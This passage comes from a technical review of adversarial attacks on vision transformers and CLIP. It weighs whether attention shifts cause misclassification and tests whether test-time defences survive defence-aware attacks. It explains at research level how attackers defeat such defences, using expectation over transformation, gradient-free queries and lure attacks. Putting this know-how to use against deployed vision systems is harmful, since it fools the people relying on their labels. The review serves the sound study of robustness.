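| Carlini–Wagner | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.942 | 0.989 |
| Patch-Fool | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Patch-Fool | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.994 | 0.780 |

PGD disturbs attention in nearly every image, but it disturbs the class token's features about as reliably, so the detection results cannot show which disturbance causes the error. The perturbation budgets were also large. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.03 for CIFAR-10 (about 8/255) and 0.06 for Tiny-ImageNet (about 15/255).

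The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that still causes an error. Under this attack, features separate attacked from clean images better than attention does, on all three datasets that Sun and colleagues used and for both patch sizes. An attack can evidently cause errors while disturbing attention less distinctly than it disturbs features.

Patch-Fool, which repaints four of the 196 patches and targets attention, shows the reverse on Tiny-ImageNet. This fits the evidence that adversarial patches draw attention to themselves. On CIFAR-10, however, both detectors are nearly perfect. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues use the last layer for CIFAR-10 but the second for Tiny-ImageNet, and by the second layer the class token may not yet have received enough information from the repainted patches for its features to change much.

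Measurements of whether attention returns under a defence are much rarer. Li and colleagues show it returning in selected attention maps for test-time padding, and Hai and colleagues show maps that stay on the object across altered views. Sun and colleagues measure how far attention moves when the autoencoder redraws part of the image, but that distance does not show whether attention moved towards the clean image's attention map.

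### Training attention back into line

If displaced attention causes the errors, training a model to keep its attention in place should make it more robust. Yu and colleagues tried this with TGA-ZSR, which fine-tunes CLIP ViT-B/32 on attacked images from Tiny-ImageNet. For each clean image x and its attacked version xₐ, the training loss is

L = L_class + 0.08 ‖M′(xₐ) − M(x)‖ + 0.05 ‖M′(x) − M(x)‖

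L_class is the ordinary classification loss on the attacked image, M′ is the text-guided map from the model in training, and M is the map from the original CLIP. The 0.08 term pulls the attacked image's map toward the clean one, and the 0.05 term keeps the maps of clean images close to what they were before training.

Yu and colleagues then tested the model on 16 datasets with 100 steps of PGD:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
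|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 64.4% |
| Classification loss only | 29.5% | 45.0% |
| Plus pull on attacked images' maps | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| Plus hold on clean images' maps | 42.0% | 56.5% |

Pulling the attacked attention maps back adds only 2.3 points of robust accuracy but 5.0 points of clean accuracy, so the drop in accuracy under attack grows from 15.5 points to about 18. Most of the improvement in robust accuracy comes from holding the clean maps in place, which adds another 10.3 points. This second term limits how much the model forgets during fine-tuning rather than returning displaced attention in attacked images, and a model that recognises more clean images has more correct answers to keep under attack. Yu and colleagues did not report results for holding the clean maps in place without pulling the attacked ones back, so the two terms may also work better together.

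A second comparison weakens the case further. When Yu and colleagues replaced the text-guided map with a Grad-CAM map, robust accuracy was 29.5% and clean accuracy 45.0%, the same as with the classification loss alone. Realigning this kind of map therefore had no measurable effect, although they describe the result as comparable to PMG-AFT and take it as support for their approach. The text-guided version probably helps because it trains each patch's feature to keep matching the class name, which constrains the feature's content and only indirectly constrains attention.

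The gain also depends on the attack. TGA-ZSR leads ordinary fine-tuning on attacked images by 12.5 points under PGD, but by only 2.6 points under AutoAttack at 1/255 (30.9% compared with 28.3%). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited. They also reduced the weight on the clean-map term from 0.05 to 0.009 for that test.

Attention changes in other kinds of robust training too. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuning a vision transformer on images with low-frequency and high-frequency corruptions changed its visual attention but did not fundamentally change its sparse representations. These representations describe the model's internal vectors as combinations of a few active features. The change in attention may have contributed to the model's behaviour under corruption,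 or it may only have accompanied some other change.

### Weights, values and their interaction

To separate the two possible causes, let A be the clean attention weights and V the clean values, with A′ and V′ for the attacked image. The change in an attention output is exactly

A′V′ − AV = (A′ − A)V + A(V′ − V) + (A′ − A)(V′ − V)

The first term is the effect of changing only the weights, and the second is the effect of changing only the values. The third is their interaction, the extra effect of moving weight towards tokens whose values the attack has changed more, or less, than the others. (The two-part split in the introduction to attention counts this interaction as part of the harm done through the values.)

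Three invented examples with two tokens show why the attention map alone is not enough. Each token's value is a single number, and the model answers correctly if the total score is positive.

In example 1, the attack changes the clean weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) and the clean values from (1, 0) to (0.2, −1). In example 2, the weights go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8) and the values from (1, −1) to (0.9, −1.1). In example 3, the weights go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.6) and the values from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.6).

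| Score | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attacked | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.16 |
| Attention restored, values still attacked | −0.04 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Values restored, attention still attacked | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.40 |

An attention map would show weight leaving the first token in all three examples. In example 1, the corrupted values do most of the harm, contributing −0.84, compared with −0.30 from the attention weights alone and −0.06 from the interaction. Restoring attention leaves the answer narrowly wrong. In example 2, the weights contribute −1.4, the values −0.1 and the interaction zero, and restoring attention corrects the answer. In example 3, restoring either the attention or the values is enough to correct it. So even if restoring attention corrects the answer, that would not prove the values were harmless.

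Evidence from real models suggests that ordinary attacks are closer to example 1. Lovisotto and colleagues found that small changes to the tokens typically act about twenty times more strongly through the values than through the attention weights. That comparison covers a single attention operation, but effects can build up across layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) reports that imperceptible changes to an image can significantly alter its representation, particularly in later layers. A small early change in attention alters the tokens from which the next layer computes its weights and values, so after a few layers, errors in the weights have contributed to errors in the values and vice versa.

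Corrupted content can also bypass attention, because each patch token carries its previous content into the next layer even when the attention weights are clean.

### Attacks aimed at attention

Some attacks aim to disturb attention instead of the model's answer. If they cause errors, that suggests disturbed attention can be enough. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, compared such an attack with others on ImageNetV2, a second test set for the ImageNet classes, at a budget of 2/255:

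| Target of the attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Feature vectors | 97.9% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Class label (PGD) | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Attacks that target attention work well, but attacks that target the features work better, and Silva and colleagues conclude that classification is easier to disrupt through the features.

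The first row is weaker evidence for a causal role than it seems. The objective covers only the last layer's attention weights between patches, excluding the class token. A standard ViT computes its prediction from the class token, and no later layer passes information from the patches to that token, so the targeted weights cannot affect the prediction. The errors must come from other changes that the perturbation causes before the last layer, which can involve attention, values or both.

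The same detail may explain why the attention objective is more effective on other tasks. In segmentation, which assigns a class to every part of the picture, the attention objective cuts the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.420 to 0.008 for ViT-S/14, while the feature objective cuts it to 0.026. Silva and colleagues suggest that such tasks depend more on spatial relations. These tasks also use the patch tokens, and the attack does disturb those tokens' attention in the last layer.

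The effect is larger in object detectors. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested DETR-R50, which applies a transformer to features from a convolutional network. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and labelling objects, falls from 42.1 to 0.97 under an adversarial perturbation of size 8/255. Random noise of the same size lowers it only to 39.9. Four ways of disturbing attention each reduce the score to below 3, and Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself.

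Random noise is not a sufficient control for that conclusion, because almost any optimised perturbation does more harm. The attack also passes through the convolutional network and can change the features from which the transformer computes its values. AFOG, which attacks the detector's output, is a better comparison, and it leaves a score of 4.1 with the same budget and number of steps. Attention is evidently an effective target in a detector. Showing that the weights alone cause the damage would require comparing this attack with one that disturbs the values equally strongly but leaves the weights nearly unchanged.

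Takahashi and colleagues studied a change in the design of attention itself. Differential attention computes two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other before applying them to the same values:

Z = (A₁ − λA₂)V

Subtracting λA₂ from A₁ is meant to cancel irrelevant attention. But if a perturbation pushes A₁ and A₂ in opposite directions, the subtraction adds their changes together. With λ = 0.8 and equally large changes, the combined change is 1.8 times as large as either one when they point in opposite directions, and 0.2 times as large when they point the same way.

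They measured the local sensitivity of the attention map, the largest change in the map relative to the size of the change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖A(x + ξ) − A(x)‖ / ‖ξ‖

Across five datasets, models with differential attention had more sensitive attention maps than ordinary models. Attacks also succeeded against them more often or about as often, and the differences were largest on datasets with few classes and smaller on ImageNet. This pattern would be expected if attention shift caused errors, but the models compared, including CLIP ViT-B/16 and its differential version, were trained separately, so their value vectors may also differ. Adding layers also made the differential models more resistant to small perturbations, so the sensitivity of a single layer does not determine a model's robustness.

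### Correcting features after the encoder

If accuracy returned while attention stayed displaced, restored attention would not be necessary for recovery. *T-VSS* (June 2026) seems to be such a case, because its defence corrects the image's feature after CLIP's encoder has finished and never runs the encoder again, but this reading depends heavily on where the correction comes from.

The defence encodes the attacked image and 63 randomly altered copies of it. It subtracts the attacked image's feature f₀ from each copy's feature fᵢ and finds the few directions that account for 90% of the squared length of these differences. It then adds one shared correction Δ, restricted to those directions, to all 64 features. A single optimisation step chooses Δ to make the predictions more confident. The defence pools these predictions using reliability weights like R-TPT's.

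On eight datasets with ViT-B/16, under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, robust accuracy is 38.4% before the correction and 45.8% after it. This 7.4-point gain cannot come from a change in attention during the correction, because the encoder has already finished by then. The gain does depend on which directions the correction uses, since accuracy is 38.2% with the same number of random directions.

However, the directions come from the altered copies, and each copy went through the encoder with its own attention weights. If cropping or recolouring returned attention to the object in some copies, their features would differ from f₀ in a useful direction, and the correction would carry over that benefit. The 38.4% before the correction also comes from pooling the copies. The result therefore shows that a defence can improve the answer without restoring attention in the attacked image, but not whether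 restored attention in the copies supplied the information.

*T-VSS* also reports that, on 50,000 ImageNet images, the attack moved the features of different copies in partly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.50 for ViT-B/16. For attacked images, 1.5 directions on average accounted for 90% of the differences between the copies and the original, compared with 8.6 for clean images. Altering an attacked image thus moves its feature mostly along one line, as one would expect if many different alterations undo the same displacement.

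The correction brings the attacked image's feature only slightly closer to the clean one, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.347 to 0.374. Accuracy rises much more than this small change might suggest, so an answer can become correct while the feature is still far from its clean position. Similarly, a defence might restore attention only partly, or move it to a different part of the object, and still recover the answer.

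### What TTP's similarity shift can show

Li and colleagues also rely on the similarity between an image's features with and without a border, which is much lower for attacked images than for clean ones. This result fits their view that the border returns displaced attention to the object, but almost any other explanation of the recovery would predict it too.

As with strong noise, a disturbance that undoes an attack must move the feature a long way, because the attack had moved it a long way. With F for the encoder, P for the operation that adds the border and δ for the perturbation, a border that undoes much of the attack gives

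F(P(x + δ)) ≈ F(P(x)) ≈ F(x)

and the similarity that the detector measures becomes

s = cos(F(x + δ), F(P(x + δ))) ≈ cos(F(x + δ), F(x))

The argument does not involve attention. The similarity would also fall if attacked features were fragile, and it would fall even if the border moved the feature from one wrong class to another.

Li and colleagues observed that padding hardly moves the feature of an attacked image whose object fills nearly the whole frame, which favours the attention account. On that account, the attack had displaced little attention, so the padding had little to restore. If all attacked features were equally fragile, padding should have moved this one too.

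The evidence is a selected example, and fragility may vary between images for other reasons. A simple check would be to add strong noise to the attacked images on which padding has little effect. If the noise moved their features as far as it moves those of other attacked images, padding's small effect would be related to attention or the picture's layout. If the noise also barely moved them, the explanation would be that their features are less fragile.

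### Exchanging attention between a clean and an attacked run

A more direct test would swap the attention weights between clean and attacked images. Researchers would choose images that the model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, and record every attention matrix for both versions. They would then run the attacked image again with the clean image's attention weights in every layer and head, while the model computed the values as usual from the attacked image. The reverse test would run the clean image with the attacked image's weights.

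The two main possibilities predict opposite results:

| Test | If attention shift causes the error | If it is only a symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image, clean weights | Most answers become correct | Most answers stay wrong |
| Clean image, attacked weights | Most answers become wrong | Most answers stay correct |

If attention weights from the clean image corrected the prediction on the attacked image, but weights from the attacked image did not cause an error on the clean one, the error would require both the attention shift and the attack's other effects. Removing the shift would then be enough to prevent it. If the attacked image's weights caused an error on the clean image, but the clean image's weights did not correct the prediction on the attacked one, either the shift or the other effects would be enough to cause an error.

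The test needs a control, because forcing any unfamiliar attention weights on a model may cause errors. Using weights from a copy of the image with random noise of the same size as the attack would show how much harm the exchange does by itself. The weights could also be exchanged one layer at a time to show where the effect begins. Exchanging them in every layer measures the total effect of the attention shift, including the changes it causes in the values that later layers compute.

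Gu and colleagues came close to such a test when they smoothed attention with a temperature. But they smoothed all the attention weights instead of restoring the clean ones, and they tested adversarial patches rather than perturbations of the whole image.

The same method can test a defence. Strong noise is a convenient choice because it restores much of CLIP's accuracy and leaves every part of the picture in its original patch. The first test would run the model on the noisy attacked image, but with the attention weights from the attacked image before noise was added. If the model still recovered, the return of attention could not be the reason. The second test would run the model on the attacked image without noise, but with the attention weights from the noisy run. If this corrected the answers, the return of attention would be enough to explain the recovery.

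Padding is harder to test in this way. If the defence shrinks the picture to make room for the padding, the stored attention weights no longer match the content of the patches. If the picture keeps its original size, the padding adds border patches, and the original run has no attention weights for them.

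## Whether recovery survives an attacker who knows the defence

Nearly all the recoveries reported for CLIP followed a defence-unaware attack. Against the bare model f, such an attacker solves

δ = arg max L(f(x + δ), y)

A defence-aware attacker, with the same budget, includes the defence D and solves

δ = arg max L(f(D(x + δ)), y)

High accuracy under the first attack shows that a perturbation fitted to f alone does little harm once D is applied. Other perturbations, just as small, might still defeat f and D together.

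A defence that only mirrors each image left to right might well defeat a perturbation computed for the original image, since every patch would then hold different pixels in a different order. But an attacker who knows about the mirroring can compute a perturbation for the mirrored image and flip it back. Accuracy would have recovered only because the first perturbation didn't account for the mirroring, and the model would be as easy to fool as before.

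Defence-aware attacks therefore help show how a defence restores accuracy. If the recovery vanishes under such an attack, the defence worked by disrupting a particular perturbation that was tuned to the undefended model, whereas if much of it survives, the defence has made the model's correct predictions harder to change.

### Gradient masking and expectation over transformation

A defence can look robust because the attack used to test it is weak. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when that gradient is flat, erratic or missing, even if perturbations within the budget would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

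*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tests the anti-adversary defence, which alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. This should almost never change the prediction, so it can add no real robustness, yet the defence's developers reported a robust accuracy of 79.2% on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues then used a gradient-free attack that needs only the predicted labels, and accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

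Expectation over transformation, the averaging that attackers use against diffusion purification, works for any random defence. It looks for a single perturbation that does harm on average:

δ = arg max E_t [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ]

Here t is a random alteration, and E_t is the average over all the alterations the defence might draw. The attacker estimates this average from a sample. The attacker has to know the range of alterations, such as the strength of the noise, but not which one the defence will draw.

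An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse a perturbation made without that knowledge, so a competent defence-aware attack should never reduce accuracy by less than a defence-unaware one. If it does, the search for a perturbation was weak and the measured accuracy is too high.

### Filters on supervised vision transformers

The filters tested in 2021 lose most of their effect once the attack takes them into account. Aldahdooh and colleagues used expectation over transformation to compute perturbations at 4/255 that should survive all five of their preprocessing operations. The table gives the top-1 error after each operation, first for the ordinary attack and then for the defence-aware one:

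| Preprocessing | ViT-B/16 | T2T-ViT-24 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 97.2% → 97.9% | 52.3% → 94.6% | 61.4% → 95.7% |
| Crop and rescale | 96.4% → 95.6% | 67.4% → 63.8% | 86.8% → 79.4% |
| JPEG | 90.2% → 94.8% | 23.9% → 70.1% | 27.9% → 85.4% |
| Total variation minimisation | 58.5% → 94.4% | 21.2% → 82.1% | 26.3% → 89.0% |
| Non-local means | 35.9% → 86.4% | 18.1% → 66.0% | 26.9% → 81.3% |

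Non-local means was the best defence for ViT-B/16 against attacks that didn't account for it, but the defence-aware attack reduces accuracy to 13.6%, removing about four-fifths of the recovery. With total variation minimisation, the attack removes nearly nine-tenths. The hybrid model, T2T-ViT-24, remains more accurate, classifying 34.0% of images correctly with non-local means and 29.9% with JPEG compression.

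The losses make sense because non-local means averages similar regions, which cancels only what varies between them. A pattern that repeats across those regions survives the averaging. The filter therefore removes the kind of perturbation that ordinary PGD produces but can let others through.

Cropping had corrected almost none of ViT-B/16's errors under the weaker attack, so a better attack has almost no recovery to remove. This is why the error hardly changes and cropping seems to be the exception.

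On the hybrid and on ResNet50, where cropping had restored some accuracy, the defence-aware attack does less harm than the ordinary one. By the check above, this points to a weak attack on cropping. Aldahdooh and colleagues say this happens because cropping repositions pixels, but an attacker who knows the crop can anticipate where the pixels will go. A more likely reason is that one perturbation had to work against five operations at once. That compromise probably weakened the attack on the other filters too, so the remaining accuracies are best treated as upper limits.

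### Nine test-time defences re-examined in 2022

Croce and colleagues gave a general warning about defences that run an optimisation for each test image. They attacked nine of them on CIFAR-10, mostly with a budget of 8/255, choosing the attack to suit each defence:

| What the defence does | Reported | Re-measured | Same model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilises features with a differential-equation layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
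| Corrects activations layer by layer (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raises the loss for all classes (hedge defence) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class (anti-adversary) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes predictions for two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes the image look unattacked to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
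| Restores structure shared by altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Denoises the image with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Every re-measured figure is lower than the reported one, and four of the nine defences lose more than half of their claimed accuracy. Four make an already robust model slightly weaker. The 34.5% figure for the layer-by-layer method comes from Croce and colleagues' rerun of the original test; its developers had claimed 50%. The defences also increase computing time by a factor of 2 to 518.

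Hedge defence matters most for CLIP because it is the defence most similar to the test-time counterattack (TTC). Croce and colleagues added it to three models trained on attacked images. The weakest model had a robust accuracy of 45.0% without the defence. Adding the defence appeared to raise this to 54.1% under an attack not designed for the defence, but accuracy was only 45.8% under an attack that was. The original evaluation of hedge defence included an attack on the full defence, but that attack did not account for the defence's random starting point.

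Two defences kept part of their gain against an attacker who knew about them. The generative purifier raised accuracy from 0.0% to 33.7% even though the attacker averaged gradients over 200 samples of the purifier's noise. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the detector-based defence raised accuracy from 10.5% to 62.0% under a defence-unaware attack and to 29.1% under a direct one. The undefended model was unusually weak, since ordinary training on attacked images gives more than 40%, but the remaining gain of 18.6 points is more than a mismatch alone would leave.

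These results apply only partly to CLIP. Croce and colleagues describe convolutional classifiers tested on small images. Several had already been trained on attacked images, so the defences had restored little accuracy that an adaptive attack could remove. Undefended CLIP has near-zero accuracy under attack, and the reported gains from its defences are 40 points or more.

### Defence-aware tests of the CLIP defences

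*ATAC* contains the most useful test so far. Su and Balogh attacked their own defence on CLIP ViT-B/32, with full knowledge of its rotations, threshold and step size. Their "lure" attack makes the views drift in the same direction, so that ATAC applies its correction, and also makes the corrected answer wrong. Their "avoid" attack tries to keep the drifts inconsistent, so that ATAC does not correct the attacked feature. They also ran a corresponding pair of attacks against TTC.

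The table lists these results alongside the published figures for the other defences. All the attacks use a budget of 4/255, but the datasets and models differ, so rows are comparable only within the same defence.

| Defence | CLIP model | Attack | Does the attack target the defence? | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps | No | 16.5% |
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | Lure | Yes | 1.1% |
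| TTC | ViT-B/32 | Avoid | Yes | 2.4% |
| ATAC | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps | No | 79.7% |
| ATAC | ViT-B/32 | Lure | Yes | 7.7% |
| ATAC | ViT-B/32 | Avoid | Yes | 24.6% |
| R-TPT | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps | No | 33.1% |
| TTP | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 100 steps | No | 39.7% |
| CSR | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 50 steps | Almost certainly not | 64.4% |
| CSR | ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack | Not stated | 52.4% |
| Drift gating with AOM | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | PGD, 100 steps | Apparently not | 72.4% |
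| ReACT-CLIP | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 10 steps | No | 61.0% |

(The TTC and ATAC averages come from the published results for six datasets. The averages printed in the paper differ by up to three points: for ATAC they are 76.7%, 7.2% and 24.3%.)

Only TTC and ATAC have figures here for both kinds of attack, and both lose most of their recovery. ATAC loses about nine-tenths of its accuracy to the lure attack. Su and Balogh rightly stress that the remaining accuracy is not trivial and exceeds what TTC retains, but an attacker can choose whichever attack works better. They also count it as an advantage that attacking ATAC takes about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 or less for TTC, but the extra time would hardly discourage an attacker.

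The avoid attack is weaker than the lure attack, even though it is meant to switch the defence off. Su and Balogh explain that its two aims conflict, because pushing the feature away from the true class tends to make the views drift back in a common direction, which triggers the correction. They suspect that the lure attack succeeds by finding perturbations that flips and rotations weaken less.

Nie and colleagues describe the attacks in their main CSR experiments by budget, length and objective, but do not state whether the attacker included the defence. The results strongly suggest that the attacker did not. Under 50 steps of PGD, CSR classifies 75.4% of attacked images correctly on the fine-grained datasets, compared with 74.8% of clean ones. An attacker trying to defeat CLIP and CSR together would have done better to leave the images unchanged, so this attack must have either targeted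 CLIP alone or failed completely. The same reasoning applies to the correction used with drift gating, which scores almost 20 points higher on attacked images than on clean ones when the gate is removed.

CSR's lower result under AutoAttack does not show whether it survives an attacker who knows the defence, because AutoAttack was run against the undefended model. On the same sixteen datasets, moving from PGD to AutoAttack lowers R-TPT's accuracy from 35.4% to about 30% and TTC's from 8.5% to 0.3%. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack stops raising the loss once it has caused an error. It may therefore leave the feature closer to the class boundary, with less evidence of the attack's direction for defences that try to reverse it. ATAC also did worse when PGD stopped at the first misclassification.

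TTP's main text reports no test against an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could try to keep the padded and unpadded features similar, so that TTP skips the defence, or to find a perturbation that still works after the image is padded. Li and colleagues' example of an object that fills the frame shows that the features can stay similar even when the attacker doesn't aim for it.

R-TPT is harder to test than the others because it is slow. In Su and Balogh's timings, it takes 916 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 18 for ATAC and 4 for CLIP alone. An attacker who goes through the whole defence at every step and averages over its random views needs many times longer. This slowness makes a weak evaluation more likely, but it isn't evidence of how R-TPT would fare against an attacker with enough computing power.

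### When the attacker knows only the model

Defenders can reasonably reply that anyone can download CLIP's weights, but a system's operator can keep its preprocessing private. For TTC, Xing and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but does not know what the user does at test time. They accept that an attacker who knew about TTC might defeat it, and their supplement outlines such an attack but reports no results for it.

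Recovery has practical value against an attacker who does not tailor the perturbation to the defence. If a perturbation were computed once against public CLIP and spread across many websites, each site would preprocess the image differently, and restoring even 40% accuracy is much better than restoring none.

Secrecy protects a defence more when the attacker needs to know more about it. Aldahdooh and colleagues computed one perturbation for five operations, and it still undid most of the recovery from non-local means on ViT-B/16. An attacker who could guess the likely filters would not have needed to know which one the defender had chosen.

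An attacker can sometimes weaken a defence without knowing about it. Su and Balogh's attack ignored ATAC, yet ATAC's accuracy fell to less than half of its usual level when the attack steered images towards a chosen wrong class. An attacker might choose that objective for unrelated reasons, such as making a picture of one product appear as another. Anyone who can submit images to the deployed system and see its labels can also search for adversarial images without gradients, as Croce and colleagues did with 10,000 queries against the anti-adversary. Each query goes through the defence, so the attacker does not need to know what it is.

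### Which explanations predict survival

Results with the anti-adversary suggest that a mismatch can restore accuracy by itself. Xing and colleagues found that it raised CLIP's robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.7% to 12.0% on ViT-B/32, and Nie and colleagues report a rise from 1.0% to 34.4% on ViT-B/16. Accuracy rose even though the class that the anti-adversary reinforces after an attack is nearly always wrong, which should entrench the error. Presumably its steps are large enough to overshoot and disrupt the perturbation, whatever their intended direction. Such a recovery should disappear under a defence-aware attack.

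The fragile-feature account also predicts that recovery will collapse if the fragility belongs to the particular perturbation. Standard PGD does not select for errors that withstand noise or rotation, but an attack that averaged over the noise would favour sturdier ones. The account predicts that recovery will survive only if every wrong position within the attacker's reach is fragile. ATAC's results count against this stronger form, at least for geometric changes, because the lure attack found perturbations within 4/255 that flips and rotations rarely undo. The same test with noise of 48/255 would be more informative, because noise of that strength destroys much more of the perturbation's structure.

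Accuracy recovered by reversing the attacker's path should disappear first when the attacker knows the defence. This recovery relies on the perturbation showing the direction away from the correct class, and an attacker who knows this can make that direction misleading.

It is harder to predict whether defences that pool many views will survive. The attacker only needs to make the average margin μ negative, which is almost exactly what expectation over transformation is designed to do. Drawing the views at random helps little, because a large pool gives nearly the same answer on every draw. Pooling can survive only if no single perturbation within the budget works on most views, which depends on how strongly the views differ rather than how many there are.

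If defences erase fine detail, part of the recovery should survive an attacker who knows the defence, because a low-pass filter limits the attacker to coarse patterns. Nie and colleagues found that such patterns need a much larger budget to do the same damage, so a filter that enforced this limit would leave the attacker much weaker. The 2021 results are consistent with partial survival for non-local means, but the recovery nearly collapses for total variation minimisation on the plain transformer.

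The clearest predictor of whether recovery survives is how strongly the purifier compresses differences between images. A purifier that shrinks the difference between any two nearby images also shrinks the defence-aware perturbation, so the attacker needs a larger one. Two results fit this. Croce and colleagues' generative purifier kept 33.7% accuracy where the model alone had none, and the diffusion purifiers kept 24% to 30% even when the attacker knew their noise. Recovery should still be only partial here too, because an attacker can look for the directions that the purifier compresses least.

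The attention account gives no firm prediction about whether recovery would survive an attacker who knows about the border. The border does not force attention onto the object, so the attacker could find a perturbation that draws attention away again, or could leave attention on the object and corrupt the values. Accuracy would collapse in both cases, but attention maps would distinguish them. If the padded image were still misclassified with attention on the object, returning attention to the object would not be enough to restore the correct answer.
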